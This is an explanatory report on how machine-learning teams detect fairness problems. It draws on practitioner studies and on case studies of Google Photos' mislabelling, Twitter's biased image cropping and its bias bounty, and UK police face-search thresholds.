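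The survey skipped questions that didn't apply to a respondent, so many of its percentages describe only part of the sample. The table paraphrases the main results.

| What respondents reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Their team has some control over collecting or curating data | All respondents | 65% |
| Their team considers fairness when it does so | The 65% with such control | 58% |
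| Their team has found possible fairness problems | 63% of respondents | 49% |
| Their team "probably" or "definitely" has undetected problems | Those whose teams had found none | 55% |
| Their team has fairness metrics | 26% of respondents | 23% |
| Their team runs automated fairness tests | 26% of respondents | 20% |
| Their team collected more training data to fix a problem | The 21% whose teams had tried a fix | 73% |
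| Their team often found serious problems only after deployment, despite user studies | Not stated | 51% |
| Their team gives fairness high priority | Not stated | 21% |
| Their team gives fairness no priority | Not stated | 36% |

### Learning from complaints

Interviewees often said that their teams discovered serious problems only when customers complained or journalists wrote about them. An engineer working on image classification said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Users also alerted Google and Twitter to faults in well-known products.

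Some teams had tested their products on people before release. A chatbot researcher said logistics limited these studies to eight or ten participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten people has a 60% chance of including nobody from it. The chatbot team tried to recruit a diverse sample, which improves the odds of including a group, but only if the recruiters think of that group.

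In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after deployment, despite user studies. The number of people who answered this question is missing. The 51% would be about 136 people if all 267 answered, but about 42 if the question went only to those whose teams had found problems.

More than half of the respondents whose teams had found no bias thought their product probably or definitely had undetected problems.

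Interviewees said their teams mostly checked for unfairness in response to particular complaints, whereas in computer security they look for weaknesses before anyone reports one. A complaint is also hard to interpret, since it may concern a single mistake or a fault that affects thousands of people. A manager of a translation product wanted a tool that could find a hundred more examples of a reported error, which would make it easier to convince colleagues.

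### Why teams missed problems

A team can't report results for a subgroup it hasn't thought of. One technical director said people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but the groups that matter depend on the product. For software that marks essays, the important distinction may be whether the writer is a native speaker. Several teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, but no team had experience of every culture its product served.

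Even when a team knows which groups to compare, it may not know who belongs to them. In the United States, privacy law and school policies typically prevent companies from collecting individual pupils' race or gender. A company may know a school's overall demographics, but that doesn't help much if only the gifted or remedial classes use its product. A team working on automated hiring built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. Interviewees worried that such guesses could be biased too, so a team would have to check the tool for bias before using it to check other systems.

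Few teams measured fairness. Of the roughly 69 survey respondents who were asked about metrics and automated tests, about 16 had fairness metrics and 14 ran automated tests. Some interviewees had searched the research literature for measures but found few that fitted their products. Much of that research concerns harms of allocation, while the problems in web search, chatbots and image captioning are often harms of representation, which are harder to count.

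Most interviewees said their organisations didn't generally recognise this work, and many did it on their own time. This helps explain why they wanted metrics so badly, since they could use a number to persuade a manager who doubted that a problem existed.

Most interviewees' teams also had no process for building balanced or representative datasets. One data scientist said of potential data, "If it is available to us, we ingest it." Although 65% of survey respondents had some control over collecting or curating data, only 25% reported control over the collection process. Many of the others presumably select and clean data that someone else collected.

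An engineer working on automated essay marking said that, to mark African American students' essays fairly, the model needed examples of their essays with high marks, which were rare in the data. The team couldn't tell which new essays deserved high marks without paying people to mark them, so finding enough good examples could mean paying to have many other essays marked too.

Teams that found a problem often struggled to tell whether the data or the model had caused it. Collecting more data was the most common remedy in the survey. One captioning team tried it first, but another treated it as a last resort because of the cost. Developers mostly guessed how much data they would need. One said the guesses were often wrong and it could take two weeks to find out.

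### A test set that revealed a bias

Before building its test set, one captioning team discussed which problems to look out for and tried to include pictures that would reveal them. Using the test set, the team found that its software often labelled female doctors as nurses, and it traced the error to imbalances in its training data. A developer credited the discovery to a test set that was "well constructed and not biased". Holstein and colleagues don't specify whether the team found the error before release.

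The team fixed the stereotyped captions by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This required no new pictures, but it made the descriptions vaguer and left the imbalance in the training data, where it could affect other captions.

The same developer said the team learned from complaints by customers in many places that a captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. Adding pictures was hard because nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like. The developer could recognise Beyoncé, but couldn't check a photograph of a Taiwanese star. A carefully designed test set can reveal the problems its designers anticipate, and these developers knew much more about gender stereotypes than about Taiwanese celebrities.

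### Who took part

How the researchers recruited interviewees favours the finding about complaints and the press. They searched for news articles about biased products and contacted the teams responsible, as well as people they already knew at more than 30 companies. Teams whose products have been in the news for bias are more likely than others to have learned of the bias from the news.

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that these teams may also have been unusually motivated to fix unfairness. If even such teams lacked metrics, data and support, less motivated teams probably did no better.

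The survey has a similar weakness. It spread through contacts, social media and online forums, so people with an interest in fairness, or a bad experience of it, were more likely to answer. Many people also declined interviews because they feared bad publicity or losing trade secrets, and it is hard to guess how their accounts would have differed.

Relying on memory may also exaggerate how common late discovery is. The interviewers asked people to recall critical episodes, and a public scandal is easier to remember than an imbalance that someone corrected in an afternoon. The study is good evidence that late discovery was a familiar experience in 2019, and its account of the obstacles is detailed and plausible. But we can't use it to estimate what share of fairness problems teams found late, because nobody counted the ones they caught early.

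### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) traces how faults in data stay hidden. In 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 people who were applying machine learning in fields such as health, farming, lending and wildlife conservation. Twenty-three worked in India or mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

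The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which a problem with data causes trouble later in a project. In their interviews, 92% of participants described at least one cascade and 45.3% described two or more.

One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. If the patrollers had trusted the model, they might have concentrated on the wrong places and left animals elsewhere unprotected.

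Such faults are hard to notice because teams usually judge their data by the finished model's accuracy, and a test set drawn from the same incomplete records has the same gaps. To find those gaps, the poaching team would have needed to compare its records with what patrollers knew.

The most common cascades, which 54.7% of participants had experienced, arose when a model trained on tidy data was used in the physical world. Dust on a lens could disrupt a model for detecting eye disease, and weather could move a traffic camera enough to make it miss violations. Some of these cascades took two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. Some of the same participants were among the 43.4% who had experienced cascades that began when developers made decisions about data without knowing enough about the field. These developers often consulted experts only after a model had gone wrong.

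Incentives discouraged careful data work among both developers and the people who recorded the data. For developers, new models led to publications and jobs, while careful work on data went largely unnoticed. The people who recorded the data often did so on top of another job. A start-up founder described a health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month no matter how well they did the work, and who eventually lost the motivation to complete the records.

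The 92% figure includes cascades that led to wasted time or an abandoned project, so it doesn't measure unfairness between groups. Most of the examples concern data quality in general. One exception was a writing tool for students, whose developer hadn't considered how it would affect students from low-income families or those with different styles of English. The study is useful here mainly because it explains why teams find problems late. A team can make a mistake while collecting data and see no sign of it until the model is used on people or in conditions that the data left out.

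### Planning a test by subgroup

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) watched teams try to plan the kind of test that might have caught such problems. They interviewed and ran workshops with 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies. They asked each team to choose a performance measure, decide which groups to compare and work out where to get the data. Seven of the ten teams completed the exercise.

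Each of the seven teams had two workshop sessions, two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to continue planning in between, but none had discussed the subject by the time they returned. This suggests that teams easily put off a fairness test with no deadline when their product has one. It doesn't prove they were indifferent, since some had other fairness work under way.

Missing demographic data was again a major obstacle. Company privacy rules restricted what teams could collect, and several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer information. But participants recognised that a test based on employees would mostly include people who wrote and talked like the developers.

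Teams couldn't test every group, and their priorities could leave out the people most at risk. Some favoured groups for whom a fix would be easy. One team had quickly improved its product for speakers of British English, who were unlikely to be the worst served. Others considered which failures might go viral or make headlines. This approach, which one participant described as "reflexive and reactive", may overlook people who can't make themselves heard online.

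Commercial interests also influenced which errors counted. One team building a fraud detector faced conflicting demands from government auditors, who wanted it strict, and money-transfer companies, which wanted fewer of their clients flagged. The companies were the paying customers, and the team largely adopted their view. Nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag. For them, the obvious measure would have been the false positive rate in their own group.

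### What fairness software adds

Developers can now download free fairness toolkits, which calculate disparities and offer ways to reduce them. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested how much these toolkits help. Eleven practitioners, who had all encountered fairness problems at work, built a model to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring. They then tried two toolkits for the first time, IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn.

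Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns, but none of the seven considered whether other columns might act as proxies, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

The toolkits also influenced what participants chose to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. The choice of label can determine who gets help, so convenience is a poor reason to change it. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the toolkits.

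According to Deng and colleagues, toolkits gave teams little help with exploring data and deciding what to predict, the stages when they could catch a bad label before training a model on it. A toolkit can calculate each group's error rate, but it would not have flagged the hospital risk score if its user had accepted cost as the right answer.

The researchers also surveyed 56 practitioners, although many skipped questions or dropped out. Of the 31 who answered a question about procedures, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it didn't, and 11 weren't sure. Of the 24 who answered another question, 22 said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. If those stakeholders ask only after a complaint, teams will test late even if they have good software.

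### Has practice changed?

The later studies show whether the same obstacles keep appearing, but their percentages can't show a trend because the questions and participants differed.

Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven big technology companies. These systems choose what to show users, such as videos, products or job advertisements. Every participant's company had a team for fairness or "responsible AI". That team usually became involved only after a model had gone online for testing with real users, and most participants could decide whether to act on its advice. Every participant spent 10% or less of their time on fairness.

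One participant said it was "not rare" to detect another bias after deployment. Some of this delay is hard to avoid. A recommender, for example, changes what people see and therefore what they click on, so records of past behaviour can't fully predict how it will affect them. Developers can test a loan model on old cases much more easily than a recommender.

But earlier involvement was possible, since the companies' legal teams joined at the start, when engineers requested data, and gave clear instructions about what they could use. Engineers valued this and wished the fairness teams would join earlier too. The interviews describe practice in 2022, when they took place, though they were published later.

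For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose projects spanned 23 countries. They did not mention fairness when recruiting participants, which avoided one weakness of the earlier research. Fairness often came second to accuracy, deadlines and missing features, and the last 14 people interviewed described no formal technique for promoting it.

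Many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. One thought a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, but a model could meet that standard while getting every case in a small subgroup wrong. A team that judges fairness by overall accuracy has no reason to look at subgroups before release.

Participants reported that concerns arose early in projects, often because of unbalanced or badly labelled data. This is some evidence that not every team learns about bias from the press. But the interviewers asked specifically about early concerns, so the answers don't show how many problems surfaced later. The sample was also small, and some participants worked on subjects such as wireless communication, where unfairness between groups of people may seem remote.

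Awareness of the data problem seems to be more common than checking for it. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of practitioners, 87% agreed that diverse datasets make systems fairer, but only 41% said their organisation audited datasets for bias.

Teams also have more to check than they did in 2019. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study that covers newer systems, extends the question of data quality to synthetic data, labels generated by models, and models' judgements of other models' work. A team that builds its product on another company's model may never see the original training data, and so may be unable to check it for gaps. It can still examine the data it adds and test the finished product on different groups.

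## Google Photos and Twitter: bias reported by users

Product teams told interviewers that they often learned of serious bias from complaints. Users of Google Photos and Twitter found two of the best-known examples and posted the evidence publicly.

### A label in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app sorts people's pictures by content, so users can search for "lake" or "dog". That summer Jacky Alciné, a software developer in Brooklyn, found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, "gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter because he expected this to get the problem fixed faster, according to *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015). Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within an hour and a half. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that he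 asked to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out what had gone wrong.

Zunger said that obscured faces can confuse image recognition, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces and on words to be careful about when labelling photos of people, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Alciné wanted to know what kind of images and people Google had used to train the system.

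Eight years later, two former Google employees who had worked on the technology said in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that the training data had contained too few photos of Black people, and that Google hadn't asked enough employees to try the feature before release. This explanation is plausible and comes from people who knew the system, but the newspaper doesn't report a test that changed only the data.

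Wider testing by staff might still have missed the fault if it was rare. Suppose the app made this mistake once in every 100,000 photographs of Black people. A test on 10,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of showing no mistakes. If users uploaded ten million, the app would make about 100 mistakes. The real error rate is unknown, but the app had 500 million users by 2018, according to WIRED, so even a very rare mistake would have reached somebody.

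### Removing the word

Google first responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test of the app on 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four terms.

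The New York Times repeated WIRED's test in 2023 with 44 images. Searches for baboons and orangutans, which had worked for WIRED, now failed too, so Google seems to have widened the block. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label at least for a while. Few people need to search for gorillas, and a repeat of the mistake would be deeply insulting. But blocking a word doesn't make the model better at recognising people, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the model has improved. It may have improved. When the newspaper showed Google Lens, a related tool, a picture of a gorilla, the tool returned photos of other gorillas without naming the animal. Google also said it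 had diversified its image datasets.

Google has since added a search feature based on its Gemini models to the app. In March 2026, after complaints about the new search, Google promised a simple way to switch back to the old one, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). Both press tests used the older search, so they don't show how the new one handles primates.

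Some years later, Google caught a similar fault before release. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that a Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that the company fixed the problem before customers had access. Developers can evidently find this kind of mistake themselves once they know to look for it.

### How Twitter cropped pictures

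Twitter showed pictures in previews of a fixed shape, so it cropped any picture that was too tall or too wide. It used to centre the preview on the most prominent face that its face detector found. Twitter said in January 2018 that the detector often missed faces and sometimes detected faces where there were none. The company replaced it with a model that predicts saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of a picture.

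Researchers measure saliency by showing pictures to volunteers and recording their eye movements. Twitter trained its model on three public datasets of these recordings, so the label was where people had looked, a proxy for what matters in a picture. The model scored each point on a grid over a new picture, and the software trimmed the picture's height or width while keeping the highest-scoring point in the frame. If the left and right sides had nearly the same scores, it cropped to the centre instead.

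In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted that the video-call program Zoom was failing to detect a Black colleague's face. His screenshot showed both men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides and got the same result. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how thousands of users then joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the software preferred McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, so the user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell.

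These experiments were good reasons to investigate, but a few pictures can't show a general preference. One user ran 92 trials with standard portraits on a plain white background, and the crop favoured Black faces. The McConnell result also depended on the software. For *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane gave the same picture to similar tools from Google and Apple. Google's tool would have shown Obama, and Apple's model gave its highest score to McConnell's tie.

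### Why the first test found nothing

Twitter had tested the model for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the method. The team put two faces in one picture, in random order, and recorded which face contained the point with the highest score. It compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, using 200 trials for each comparison. The company admitted that it should have published the test at the time so that others could repeat it.

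Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to people using the crop in ways the team hadn't anticipated. A simpler explanation is that the test was too small. If the model had no preference, the result of 200 trials would usually fall between about 43% and 57% by chance. Twitter later estimated that the crop chose the white person 54% of the time. A test of 200 trials has only about a 20% chance of detecting a preference of that size, and about a 60% chance of detecting the 58% preference that Twitter found for women.

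The first test also examined race and gender separately, so it did not compare Black women with white women. The later study found a wider racial gap in that comparison.

### Twitter's second study

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a much larger version of the test for the company. They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and ethnic group. They drew one photograph at random from each of two groups, joined the pair side by side and noted which person the model chose. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A model without a preference would choose each group half the time.

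| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but their most popular examples suggested a much stronger one. The figures are precise to within about one percentage point for this collection of photographs. They are less certain for other photographs, because the collection included only 213 photographs of white women, which the researchers reused many times.

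Part of the racial gap seems to come from contrast. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for white women shrank and the preference among men switched to Black men. The preference for women over men remained. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out more, and joining two pictures changed the contrast between each face and its surroundings. This would also explain why the user who tested portraits on a white background got the opposite result. The researchers call these explanations speculative and say they wouldn't excuse the disparity.

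The software always chose the point with the highest score, which made small differences matter more. If a thousand people posted a picture in which the model scored one face at 0.51 and the other at 0.49, all thousand previews would show the first face. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. Choosing a point at random in proportion to the scores would split the previews almost equally between the two faces, without changing the training data. But the same picture's preview would then vary from post to post, and would sometimes focus on something dull.

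### Crops that missed the head

Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photographs of each gender and found at most three in each group in which the crop missed the head. The usual reason was a number on a sports shirt or a badge, and the pattern was the same for men and women.

Prabhu and colleagues got a very different result when they tested the kind of picture users had complained about. They collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of walls covered in logos. Twitter's software cropped 138 of them, or 41%, to the body, often because it had focused on a logo. The study included no men, so it doesn't show that women fared worse than men, and the rate for ordinary photographs is probably much lower. Still, the explanation that the software focused on a logo does little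 to help a woman whose head was cropped out. Yee and colleagues make a similar point, since viewers see only the crop.

### Dropping the crop and paying for faults

In May 2021 Twitter's mobile apps began showing standard-shaped photos uncropped, and people could see before posting how their photos would appear. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) concludes that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". Yee and colleagues had argued that equal rates across groups wouldn't be enough, because the model couldn't understand what a picture meant. Cropping someone out of a photo of software engineers means something different from cropping them out of a photo of criminals.

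That summer the company published the model and held a week-long contest, open to anyone, to find further harms, with prizes from $500 to $3,500. It borrowed the idea from computer security, where firms pay "bug bounties" to people who report weaknesses. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that the winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the model favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs, and that it preferred English text to Arabic in memes. Twitter, whose own study had covered only race and gender, also mentions a bias against people with white hair in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

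AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that the crop the contest examined was relatively unimportant and that users could already test it by posting pictures. Opening the software that ranked people's timelines would have been a bigger step. The contest also gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, told Tech Brew that this discouraged work on small groups such as trans people, who can suffer some of the worst harms.

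### Did the eye-tracking data cause it?

After the contest, Twitter suggested that the model had learned many of its biases from the eye-tracking data, but added that bias isn't purely a data problem. Volunteers in such studies are often students, according to Tech Brew, so their viewing habits may differ from other people's. However, Yee and colleagues didn't examine whether the eye-tracking data contributed to the disparities, and the prizewinning findings describe the finished model's biases without identifying their source.

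Training a model on where people look does not inevitably produce crops that miss the head. Apple, like Twitter, trained its model on eye-tracking data, yet when Prabhu and colleagues combined Apple's model with Twitter's cropping rule, the crops kept the face in all 336 red-carpet photographs. Apple's eye-tracking records may have differed from Twitter's, however. Prabhu and colleagues still found racial and gender biases in the tools of all three companies.

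Researchers could check the racial preference more directly, because Twitter's three datasets are public. They could take the pictures that show both a Black and a white person and see whom the volunteers looked at first. If the volunteers favoured white faces, the model may have learned this preference from the labels. If they didn't, the cause must be something else, such as too few pictures of Black people or the model's design.

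### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues call what the Twitter users did "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people detect, question and try to understand a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. Their paper draws on 15 cases, including Google Photos, and divides the process into four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others, develops and tests possible explanations (often with others' help), and presses for a remedy. Many audits don't go through all four phases.

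Users are good at finding visible faults that depend on local knowledge. They may speak languages and belong to communities that the development team does not, and they use products in situations nobody planned for. Some faults need only one example to justify a fix, such as Google Photos labelling a picture of a Black person "gorilla". Bias in Twitter's cropping was harder to judge because any crop of a picture with two people far apart leaves one of them out. Users needed many comparisons to show a pattern, and they could make them only because anyone could post a picture and see the result within seconds.

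The amount of publicity a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In January 2019, more than a year before Madland's tweet, a user pointed out that Twitter had cropped the heads off two women in a news picture but kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site still scored it 2.5 out of 10. This was easy to prove but got little attention, perhaps because guests could discuss it only in their hotel reviews. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that didn't advertise. They got far more publicity and filed nearly 700 lawsuits, but never proved their claim.

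The 15 cases can't show how often complaints succeed. Shen and colleagues started from cases they knew and searched news and social media for more, so complaints that nobody noticed are mostly missing.

Complaints are least effective at revealing bias when people can't see how a system treated others. One of the 15 cases concerns Apple's credit card. An entrepreneur named Hansson noticed that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. They could compare limits because they were married. The difference was reason to suspect bias, but one couple's limits couldn't establish a pattern across thousands of customers.

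Most people who are refused a loan or a job have nobody to compare themselves with. With its €1,000 threshold, the hypothetical bank misjudged half of all farmers, but each farmer would see only his own refusal. He also couldn't prove the bank wrong, because without the loan he would have no chance to repay it. Patients passed over because of the hospital risk score were in a similar position. Researchers found the fault by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 people, which no patient could have done.

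## UK police face search: bias found in a system already in use

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that their software for identifying suspects from photographs was more likely to suggest the wrong person if the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. They changed a setting to reduce the bias, then changed it back a month later because the software was producing fewer leads. The police therefore kept using a system they knew was biased, whereas in most of the earlier cases the makers hadn't noticed the fault.

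### How a search works

The software searches the Police National Database, which forces across the UK use to share records. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. Forces search these photographs about 25,000 times a month.

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, which might come from a CCTV camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media. This picture is called the probe. Software from Cognitec scores how similar each custody photograph is to the probe and returns a ranked list of candidates. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting.

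Police can limit how many candidates the software returns and set a threshold score that candidates must exceed. Without a threshold, a search returns candidates even when the person in the probe image isn't in the database.

### From the 2021 upgrade to publication

The Home Office dates face search in the database to 2013, while the journalists Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces have had it since 2014. The search algorithm was new in 2021, and police were already using it when the Home Office tested it in 2022. It returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but it produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups.

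In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute. NPL used photographs that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 for a test of another company's software, so the Home Office could probably have ordered this test sooner. At the same time, officials were working to significantly increase the number of face searches.

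Police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face search and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025.

### The laboratory's test

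The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used pictures of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from acting and extras agencies. The pictures included custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. Researchers mixed one portrait of each volunteer into about 180,000 real custody photographs, known as filler images. Asian, Black and white people each made up about a third of the filler, with roughly equal numbers of women and men in each group.

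In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the person in the probe. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the researchers left the person's portrait out of the database, as happens when police search for someone they have never photographed, so every candidate was wrong.

The second kind of search gives the false positive identification rate, which applies the idea of a false positive rate to whole searches:

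false positive identification rate = searches for absent people that return a candidate above the threshold / all searches for absent people

The table gives this rate at a threshold of 0.8, on a scale specific to Cognitec's software.

| Person in the probe | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

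Out of 1,000 searches for Black women who weren't in the database, about 99 would return somebody else, compared with about four for Black men and about one for white women. This error occurred in 5.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% of searches for those aged 42 or over.

The software's error rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 5.5% for all Black people and 3.8% for all women. Separate results for sex and ethnicity would have hidden how badly it did on Black women.

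The figures are uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women. Allowing for sampling error, their true rate of false matches could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. The rate for white women seems to come from a single false match, so the widely reported claim that the software was almost 100 times worse for Black women is very rough. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap between white people and the other two groups, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

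The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike, so false matches should be more common in real searches at the same threshold. The ratio between groups' false match rates may be smaller, though. White women outnumber Black women by 13 to one in the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, so a search for a white woman probably covers many more people who could resemble her than a search for a Black woman does.

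### Who bears the error

A false match affects the person whose custody photograph the search returns, who may become a suspect. It doesn't directly affect the person in the probe, whom police are trying to identify anyway. The software mostly returns candidates of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe, so most of the people wrongly returned in those 99 searches would be Black women.

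The laboratory estimated what would happen if probes had the same mix of people as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, although they account for only about 1% of the arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests. (The calculation kept the balanced test database, so the real shares would differ.)

However, whom police search for can matter more than the algorithm. If the probes were split equally among all six groups, Black women's share of the wrong top candidates would be 37% instead of 9%. A force that searched for Black women more often would expose more of them to false matches, even if the software's error rate were the same for every group.

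Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes many people whom police never charged. One biometrics commissioner put the number of photographs held unlawfully in the hundreds of thousands, and another estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million, according to Computer Weekly. Deleting those photographs would prevent some false matches without changing the software.

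### A cause nobody has traced

The laboratory tested only the software's output, not Cognitec's training data, so the results can't establish whether that data caused the disparity.

NIST has noted that gaps in the training data are one possible cause of false positives. A shortage of Black women in the data would fit these results better than a shortage of Black faces overall, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. Differences in picture quality are a less likely cause, because the volunteers' pictures were generally good.

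Cognitec could test the explanation by retraining the algorithm with more photographs of Black women and comparing the false positive rates. The police didn't need to wait for this test to reduce false matches, because they could raise the threshold.

### What a higher threshold costs

The next table shows how the threshold affected the laboratory's test results. The second column gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

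| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An auditor who reported only the ratio between groups' false-match rates would recommend the wrong threshold. The ratio is smallest at the lowest threshold, 0.70, where Black women's rate is about five times white women's, compared with about 100 times at 0.80. But far more people are wrongly matched at 0.70, where nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women who are not in the database return an innocent person.

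Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 seems worthwhile because it removes almost nine-tenths of the false positives for Black women, while the share of searches that find the right person falls by only 1.6 percentage points. Raising it to 0.90 removes all the false positives in the test but creates a gap in correct matches, with the software finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A missed match can harm the victim of a crime, because police may never catch the offender.

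Police could also use a higher threshold only for the groups with the most false matches, as the hypothetical bank could for farmers. At 0.85 the software still found 98.0% of Black women, close to the 98.6% of white women it found at 0.80. But to choose the threshold, an operator would have to guess the sex and ethnicity of an unknown person, often from a poor picture.

### Why police reversed the change

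After hearing the results in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey describe, the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender. It also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

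This is a much greater loss than expected from the laboratory's figures. One likely reason is that the volunteers' faces were large and in focus, whereas a real probe may be a blurred still from a security camera. The right person's custody photograph may then get a low score, and a strict threshold will exclude it. The laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their pictures.

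But a potential match isn't always correct. In 42 of every 100 searches, the system now returned no candidates where it would previously have returned at least one. Some of those 42 searches would have returned only the wrong people, but the published figures don't show how many. In 2023–24 Police Scotland recorded 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. That suggests many potential matches produce no useful lead, although Scottish searches may not be typical.

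To measure how many correct matches the higher threshold loses, the police could rerun old searches at both settings, using cases in which other evidence later confirmed who was in the probe image. The fall from 56% to 14% shows that officers had fewer names to pursue, but not how many offenders they would have missed.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using in late 2025. According to the Home Office's summary, at the "operational setting" the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, it achieved this rate at thresholds of up to about 0.80, but not at 0.85, so the disparity was probably large at the setting forces were using.

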